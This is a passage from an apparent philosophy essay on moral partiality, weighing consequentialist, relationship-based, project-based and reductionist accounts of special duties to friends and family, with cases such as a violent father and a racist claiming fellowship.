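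This is a strong reply to anyone who wants morality to leave a prosperous life undisturbed, but it is less effective in George's case. In a world without poverty or war, utilitarians would ask for far fewer sacrifices, but they would still expect people to give up a deep commitment for a slightly larger benefit to others. Scanlon can ask whether a person could reasonably reject a rule that required this, and the commitment's importance in that person's life would count towards the answer. Utilitarians count the commitment only as an amount of well-being, which other people's gains can always exceed.

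### Friends on a condition

Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argued in 1995 that Railton's theory does not make room for friendship. They accepted that a sophisticated consequentialist can feel real affection and act on it without calculating. But they objected that she keeps each friendship only on the condition that having it does the most good, and that the conditions on which people keep a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. Suppose Juan enjoys a colleague's company but would drop him as soon as he stopped being useful to Juan's career. Even if Juan never thought about his career when they were together, they would not be close friends. The colleague would be no more secure if Juan's condition were the general good instead of his career, though that is a nobler condition.

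People do end friendships for moral reasons, for example when a friend turns out to be cruel, but in such cases the friend has done something that makes the friendship hard to continue. A consequentialist might have to end a friendship with someone who has done nothing wrong, because another person would benefit more from her company.

Elinor Mason answered in 1998 that this misdescribes what a consequentialist would be prepared to do. Friendship is among the best things in people's lives, and nobody can have it while ready to leave whenever they could use their time better. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to become someone who does not treat friends that way. She should ask whether her general disposition to make and keep friends does more good than the alternatives, not whether each friendship does. If the disposition does, she will stay with a particular friend even after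 learning that leaving would do slightly more good, because the disposition rules out leaving for that reason.

Mason's friend is therefore much more reliable than the one Cocking and Oakley describe. She would still give up friendship as a way of life if she found that a life without friends would do more good, but few people will ever find this. Many people with other moral views accept a similar condition, since they would give up a way of life if they became convinced that it was seriously wrong. But when she stays although leaving would do more good, a utilitarian who judges single acts must say that she acts wrongly. If she agrees, she will regard some of her most loyal acts as mistakes, even though she was right to become someone who could not avoid them.

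## What could justify partiality in its own right

Jeske (2020), in *Consequentialism and Partiality*, argues that consequentialist defences of friendship like Railton's are misguided, because the issue is how a moral theory justifies partial behaviour, not how much of it the theory can justify. When Juan looks after Linda, his reason seems to be that she is Linda, or that she is his wife. If that reason is also what makes looking after her right, step 5 is false.

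A consequentialist might try to agree with Juan by claiming that friendship and marriage are good in themselves, apart from the happiness they bring. Brink (2001), in *Impartiality and Associative Duties*, replies that Anna would still have no more reason to help her own friend than to give the same benefit to a stranger's friend.

People who deny step 5 may be defending either of two claims. *The Ethics of Partiality* (Lange 2022) distinguishes options, which permit a person to favour herself or people close to her when something else would be impartially better, from associative duties, which require her to favour people close to her. Scheffler's permission is an option. Someone who neglects an associative duty wrongs the friend or relative she owes it to. These duties can be demanding. A father may have to risk his life to pull his own child out of a river, though he would not have to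 do so for a stranger. If his sister and a stranger both need help, he may have to help his sister even though the stranger's need is more urgent. Most people believe in both options and duties, so an account of partiality should explain both or show that one is an illusion.

### Projects, relationships and persons

The first account starts from commitments that help to make someone the person they are, such as George's opposition to chemical weapons. Williams called these ground projects, and he thought that someone who gave one up might have no reason left to be moral. Playing the drums would count as a ground project only if it took up a large and continuing part of the drummer's life. Susan Wolf made a related point in 1982 by imagining a "moral saint", someone whose every act is as morally good as possible. A saint would have no time to read novels or learn the oboe, and Wolf thought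 that few of us would want to be like that.

This account explains options well. The drummer may practise this evening although he could do more good elsewhere, because his life would hardly be his own if he always had to stop. The account has more trouble with duties. The drummer does nothing wrong if he gives up the drums, but a man does wrong if he loses interest in his friend and ignores her calls for help. Sarah Stroud suggested in 2010 that many relationships are joint projects, and that joint projects can create duties. This is plausible for a friendship or a marriage, where one person lets the other down by quitting. But parents have some of their strongest duties to newborn babies, who do not share in any project. Wolf avoids this problem by using projects to explain only permissions and explaining duties in some other way, for example by the vulnerable position in which we may have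 put the other person.

On the second account, the relationship itself justifies partiality. Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake necessarily involves seeing it as a source of reasons to treat the other person specially. A man who claimed to value a friendship, but saw no more reason to help this friend than to help anyone else, would not really value it. Scheffler concluded that a morality which rejected partiality altogether would conflict with our nature as valuing creatures, and would be "an incoherent enterprise". A utilitarian can reply that this only shows what people with friends will believe, and that such beliefs are useful. But if she thinks that people are *right* to value their friends for their own sake, and Scheffler has described correctly what this involves, she has to accept that they are right about their reasons too.

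Niko Kolodny holds that relationships have final value, or value for their own sake, and that this value grounds the duties. Others think the reasons need no such grounding. Jeske defended this position in a 2008 book. *Rationality and Moral Theory*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the book in detail. Jeske argues that reasons of friendship are agent-relative, like my reason to eat a sandwich when I want one, but do not depend on anybody's desires. On her view, only your friends have special reasons to treat you well, and they have them whether or not they want you to do well. The reviewer finds it odd that relationships which improve our lives in many ways should give us reasons that do not depend on our needs or happiness. It is also odd to suppose that such reasons must be either wholly present or wholly absent between a person and her hairdresser, or on a first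 date.

Simon Keller objects that people who act for a friend think about the friend, not the friendship. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* reports his adaptation of Williams's example of the drowning wife, in which it would be odd for the husband to explain the rescue by exclaiming "That's my marriage!" In *Partiality* (2013), Keller argues that the reason to help comes from facts about the individual being helped. The relationship is only an enabler, a background condition that allows those facts to be a reason for the person helping. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. For example, a promise gives me a reason to act only if nobody forced me to make it. My reason is that I promised, and the absence of force allows the promise to count. In the same way, Juan's reason to rescue Linda is Linda, and their marriage allows her value to be a reason for him.

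Keller thinks it "would be depressing" if people were regularly mistaken about their own reasons when they act out of love. Kolodny can answer that valuing a relationship already involves caring about the other person, so Juan may think only of Linda even though his reason comes from their marriage. This seems a fair reply, since a man who keeps a promise to meet his sister may also think about her and not about the promise.

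Errol Lord, whose account also treats relationships as enablers, raised another worry about the individuals view. If a person's value gives me a reason only when I have a relationship with her, strangers seem to have no claims on me at all. In that case the account does not explain why Juan should put Linda first, because strangers have no claims for hers to outweigh. A defender can say that everyone's value gives everyone some reason, and that a relationship makes this reason stronger or adds others to it. In Lord's *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses*, everyone shares a feature that makes them lovable, but each person's particular qualities provide the reasons for loving them. Kant's followers can welcome the idea of a shared feature, since it means that Anna can love her friend for her jokes without thinking that people who tell no jokes matter less.

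All these accounts support helping a friend, at least when the friendship is going well, but they differ on people whose claims on us are less clear.

### A violent father and an unknown daughter

Suppose a man's father beat him throughout his childhood. The father is now old and needs care. If providing it is not part of the son's projects, the projects account gives him no more reason to care for his father than for any other old man. Many people will think this is right, but the account gives the same answer about a devoted father whose son has simply become bored with him.

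Someone who appeals to relationships can distinguish the two fathers, because the son of the devoted father has a relationship worth valuing, whether or not he still values it, and the son of the violent father does not. The violent father is a problem for the individuals account, because he has the same worth as any other human being and is still his son's father. Keller could say that violence prevents a family tie from enabling anything. That is plausible, but he would then have to judge which relationships are good, so his account would depend on the same judgements as its rival.

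Suppose a man discovers that he has an adult daughter he has never met. She plays no part in his projects, and they have no shared history to value. Whether he has special reasons to help her depends on whether fatherhood is itself a relationship that gives reasons. The individuals account doesn't settle the matter either, because we still have to decide whether biology is enough to make her value count specially for him.

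People disagree about this case, and we can't settle it with any of the three accounts. An anonymous sperm donor has the same biological relation to his children, but few people think he must put them before strangers. People who think the man in this case should pay for his daughter's medical treatment before a stranger's may be relying on the fact that he helped create a child who needed care and received none from him. This reason comes from a general duty to help people whose needs one has caused, and has little to do with fellowship between relatives.

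### A racist who claims only fellowship

The racist we met earlier thought that one race mattered less than others. Another racist might instead say that he feels a bond with people of his own race, as others do with their families, and therefore gives them jobs and help first. He accepts that people of other races may do the same, so his principle is universal, and he makes no false claim about anybody's worth. He argues that if Anna may favour her daughter, he may favour people of his own race.

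Williams's account is vulnerable to this question, because a racist cause can be as central to one man's life as marriage is to Juan's. A defender can require the project to be worthwhile, but the racist will say that his is, and the defender then needs an independent argument that it is not.

On the relationships account, the obvious answer is that he has no relationship with most of the people he favours. Anna raised her daughter, whereas he has never met them and knows only their appearance or ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can consistently believe that friendship grounds special obligations and shared ethnicity does not, but that they have to explain which relationships do and why. My explanation also excludes most of one's fellow citizens, whom Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel would not want to exclude because they base partiality largely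 on the political community that formed a person's identity.

A defender of patriotism could point to what citizens do together, such as paying taxes and living under laws they all help to make. A defender of solidarity within a persecuted minority could point to a shared history of resisting mistreatment. Both groups share a common life or struggle, even if most of their members have never met, whereas a racist who appeals only to ancestry can point to neither. But a racist organisation may also have a long history of common struggle. Excluding it also requires judging that some common enterprises are not worth valuing, because their purpose is to deny other people what they are due.

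A feeling of fellowship does little to justify partiality. In her introduction to the special issue of *Les ateliers de l'éthique*, Tappolet cites a study by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues, who divided people into teams arbitrarily. After a short time, the members of each team judged their own side to have better qualities than the other. If people can feel this way about an arbitrary team, the feeling is poor evidence that a group has a special claim on them. Partialists have to accept that the same is true of warm feelings towards families, so they need some other justification.

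### Duties that nobody agreed to

Scheffler first set out the voluntarist objection, which is made on behalf of the people who have special duties. A woman may have to make sacrifices for her parents that she would not have to make for a stranger, although she never agreed to be their child. If such duties can bind her without her consent, other people's claims seem to limit her freedom for reasons outside her control.

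One reply is that the duties rest on agreement, or on something like it. Spouses make vows, and friends encourage each other to rely on them. But Jeske argues that a person can choose to become a parent without making any promise, explicit or implicit, and still acquire special reasons to care for the child. The other main reply is that some duties are unchosen. Nobody consented to the duty not to hit people, or to the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond. A voluntarist can respond that everybody has those duties to everybody, and that she objects to unchosen duties that give particular people a larger claim on her life than on other people's.

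Jeske largely sides with the voluntarist, holding in her 2008 book that people acquire reasons of intimacy only through their own voluntary acts. One of her arguments is that, on many other views, "the evil things that others do to us generate special obligations for us". The violent father illustrates the problem, since he forced on his son the whole relationship that is supposed to create the duty.

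This position is hard to accept because it implies that people have no fundamental obligations to their parents or siblings. Jeske's reviewer objects that if common sense is wrong about siblings, perhaps it is also wrong about friends, and Jeske's case for reasons of friendship depended on common sense. If duties to siblings exist but derive from more general duties, perhaps duties to friends do too. Jeske could answer that careful reflection weakens the belief about siblings and leaves the belief about friends intact, but many devoted brothers and sisters would not find this to be true of themselves.

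On one possible compromise, a grown woman might owe something to the parents who cared for her for twenty years, even though she did not choose them, provided that the relationship was good and that she can limit what she gives up for it. The relationship must be worth valuing, as in the case of the two fathers, but she need not have consented to it.

### What the third person loses

Scheffler's distributive objection is made on behalf of the people outside the relationship. Suppose Anna, Ben and Dina each have four hours a week to help others, and each divides the time equally between the other two. Then Anna and Ben become friends. The table uses invented figures to show how many hours of help each person receives.

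| | Anna | Ben | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the friendship | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Anna and Ben each move one hour from Dina to the other | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Anna and Ben each give the other one extra hour from their own leisure | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Anna and Ben already have a friendship that Dina lacks. In the second row, they also get more help than before, and she gets half as much. It seems unfair that people who have already gained gain again at the expense of someone who has not. The unfairness is worse if Dina was poorer to begin with, as when the citizens of a rich country believe they owe the most to each other.

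Partialists usually reply that Anna comes to owe Ben more without owing Dina any less, as in the third row. She fulfils her new duty to Ben in time that was hers to use as she liked. This is a good answer as long as there is enough time and money.

Anna's friendship with Ben can leave Dina worse off. If Ben and Dina are both drowning and Anna can reach only one, she will go to Ben, whereas before the friendship Dina had an even chance. Dina may also lose kindnesses that Anna used to do for her without owing them. A partialist can reply that most people have friends and relatives of their own, so Dina will come first with somebody else. This makes partiality fairer overall, and may explain why we think it worse to neglect a lonely neighbour than a popular one. But it does not help people whom nobody puts first, and it justifies partiality by its general effects, which an impartialist could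 also do. Anyone who thinks friendship gives reasons in its own right should probably admit that Dina loses something, and that Anna wrongs nobody by putting Ben first.

### Deriving special duties from general ones

Reductionists think special duties follow from more general ones. If they are right, we may not need a separate account of partiality. Juan has promised to look after Linda, she has been good to him, and she has arranged her life around his support. Duties to keep promises, show gratitude and help those we have made vulnerable would explain most of what he owes her. Thomas Hurka suggests instead that love strengthens our general duty to benefit people.

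A reduction of this kind doesn't necessarily support step 5. If Juan's duty comes from a promise, and promises bind people independently of their results, his tie to Linda matters beyond its effects on the total good. Only a reduction to the duty to do as much good as possible would restore step 5, and indirect utilitarians attempt this reduction.

Brink's version starts from what connects a person with his own future. He thinks someone remains the same person over time because his mental life is continuous, with today's beliefs and intentions growing out of yesterday's, and does not split between two people. He combines this with Aristotle's idea that friends share thought and discussion. Friends who do so for years shape each other's beliefs and aims, somewhat as a person's earlier self shapes his later self. Anna's reason to care about her own future therefore extends, though less strongly,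 to her friend. Brink classes his view as reductionist in Scheffler's sense, but it does not require anyone to choose their duties, since people can come to share a mental life without deciding to.

The idea explains why partiality comes in degrees, and it also helps with bad relationships. Some philosophers hold that past association settles both who has special duties and what the duties are, which suggests that a cruel family or a corrupt gang could decide what its members' duties are. On Brink's account, the history grounds the duty without settling what it requires. But a violent father may have shaped his son's mind more than any friend has. Brink could reply that the goodwill in Aristotle's picture matters as well as the influence. Then influence alone doesn't ground the duties, and we again have to judge whether the relationship is a good one.

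The account also depends on prudence, because Anna can have special reason to care for her friend as something like an extension of herself only if she has special reason to care for herself. Utilitarians deny that she has this reason, so Brink's argument will not persuade them. It may persuade someone who already accepts prudence and doubts only that friends can have the same sort of claim.

Supporters of irreducible duties have no decisive reply to the reductionists. R. Jay Wallace, who defends such duties, admits that there is no knock-down argument for them. Lange suggests comparing in detail what people owe to friends with what they owe to others, to see how much the general duties leave out. Celebrating a friend's good news may be an example. It is hard to derive from promises or vulnerability, but someone who does not care about a friend's good news is clearly failing as a friend.

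### Crisp against partiality

Roger Crisp criticised partiality in a 2018 lecture, *Against Partiality*. His later doubts about egoism rest on the thought that being one person and not another is an insecure basis for a reason, and they can also be raised against favouring friends and family. Suppose Anna can give a medicine to either her daughter or Ben's son, and it would do each child exactly as much good. The girl needs it no more than the boy does, and her life is worth no more. Anna's special reason to favour the girl seems to rest entirely on the fact that the girl is *hers*. If being Anna gives her only a weak reason to favour herself, being the girl's mother may give her no stronger reason to favour the girl.

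But a relationship involves more than calling someone "mine". Anna raised this girl, knows her fears, and is the person she calls for at night. Ben can recognise all this as well as Anna can. So a partial parent can point to facts that an egoist lacks, and can use them to resist the comparison with egoism that Rachels's and Pettit's arguments suggest.

An impartialist will answer that Ben has a history with his son too. From outside, there are two similar pairs of people, and only Anna's place in one of them gives her a reason to help that child. That is true, but promises work the same way. If Anna and Ben each promise to visit a sick neighbour, the two promises are of the same kind, yet Anna has a special reason to keep hers because she made it. Jeske groups reasons to keep promises with reasons of friendship, as reasons that belong to particular people and do not depend on their desires.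 The comparison will not persuade a utilitarian, who doubts that promises matter in themselves. But anyone else who rejects partiality because it depends on one's place in a relationship has reason to doubt promises too.

### What people's judgements can show

In *What We Owe to Family* (2020), the psychologists Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young asked participants to rate the moral goodness and trustworthiness of people who helped strangers or relatives. When helpers did not have to choose between the two, participants thought better of those who helped a stranger than of those who helped a relative. When helpers had to choose, participants thought worse of those who helped the stranger. They also judged neglecting a relative more harshly than neglecting a stranger. But if a helper's role required impartiality, they thought better of someone who chose the stranger.

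These results fit well with the idea that helping relatives is a duty. People give someone little credit for helping a relative, much as they would for paying a debt, and they blame those who don't help. They also seem to think that officials must set this duty aside. This is evidence against any claim that ordinary people already think like utilitarians, such as Sidgwick's appeal to the "plain man".

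It is weaker evidence that the duty exists. Natural selection may explain why people believe in it, and whether this discredits the belief is unresolved. The participants also rated the helpers' characters, and a utilitarian can judge people's characters separately from their acts, as Railton did with Juan. She can agree that a man who abandons his mother for a stranger is probably less trustworthy and still think he acted rightly.

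We also cannot tell from the judgements which account of partiality is correct. Jeske claims that common sense treats reasons of intimacy as fundamental. Her reviewer replies that a theory may support common-sense judgements without being part of common sense, and that the distinction between fundamental and derivative reasons confuses even people with philosophical training. Participants who condemn the man who left his mother may be thinking of her as a person, of their relationship, or of everything she did for him, and their ratings would look the same in each case.

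### Where partiality stops

Partiality might affect whom a person may harm as well as whom she should help. Lange describes the view that a mother may sometimes inflict a harm to get her child something the child badly needs, even when it would be wrong to do so for a stranger's child. It might also be wrong to injure one's sister slightly to save a stranger from a much greater injury, even if it would be permissible to injure another stranger in the same way.

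Most people would probably forgive a mother who broke a shop window to reach medicine her daughter urgently needed, but hardly anyone thinks she may kill a stranger to get her a kidney. If partiality simply multiplied the importance of the daughter's interests, a large enough multiplier would permit the killing, which is Kagan's objection to Scheffler's rule. A better explanation is that the daughter has a claim on her mother's time, money and effort, but not on the stranger's body, which is not her mother's to give. Keller adds that the stranger has the same worth as the daughter, and it is reasonable to think that this worth always counts against killing him. Williams's account sets no such limit, because it allows a ground project to override impartial morality.

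None of this explains exactly when small harms are permissible. The broken window may be excusable mainly because the mother can pay for it later, in which case we should also excuse a stranger who broke it for the girl's sake.

Some philosophers argue that soldiers may not appeal to partiality when they kill to protect fellow citizens, since people may not kill to protect fellow citizens in other settings. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021) objects that some relationships give reasons for partiality only in certain contexts or about certain goods. A colleague may have a claim on your help with a deadline but not with the rent. If the tie between citizens is restricted in this way, its weakness in ordinary life does not prove that it is weak in war. But anyone who claims that citizenship counts only in war must explain why.

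In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham denies that only an impartial principle can reliably protect outsiders. An impartial spectator who wanted to maximise human welfare might decide to enslave or eliminate some people, while a theory of virtue that starts from partial principles can give reasons to respect everyone. The dispositions a person needs to live well are connected, so someone who trains herself to be callous towards strangers may not be able to stay kind at home. This is probably true of most people, but some affectionate fathers have done terrible things at work, so the safeguard is uncertain.

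Friends may also expect partiality in what we believe. Keller and Stroud both argue that good friends give each other the benefit of the doubt, and Stroud observes that we put more effort into explaining away bad evidence about a friend than about a stranger. If Anna hears that her friend has stolen money, she should perhaps look harder for an innocent explanation. But she should not do so as a juror, and if she employs her friend, she has other people's money to protect.

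A related question is whether we may care less about our enemies than about strangers. Lange gives the example of a person who offers a stranger one unit of happiness when he could have given an adversary three. If the adversary is a bully, we might explain this impartially by saying that bullies deserve less. We are allowing partiality only if we say that the bully's victim may discount the bully's interests more than anyone else may. Permitting this would be dangerous, since people who hate each other often both believe they are the victim.

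The strongest limit on partiality may come from need. *The Scope and Limits of Partiality* (Jeske 2024) defends the relationships account against its rivals, but also holds that we have equally fundamental reasons to care for people in need, whether they are friends or strangers. Special reasons therefore do not by themselves justify the way people actually favour those close to them. Anna may have a good reason to buy her daughter a new bicycle, one that does not depend on total welfare, and still have a stronger reason to pay for a stranger's child to have malaria treatment.
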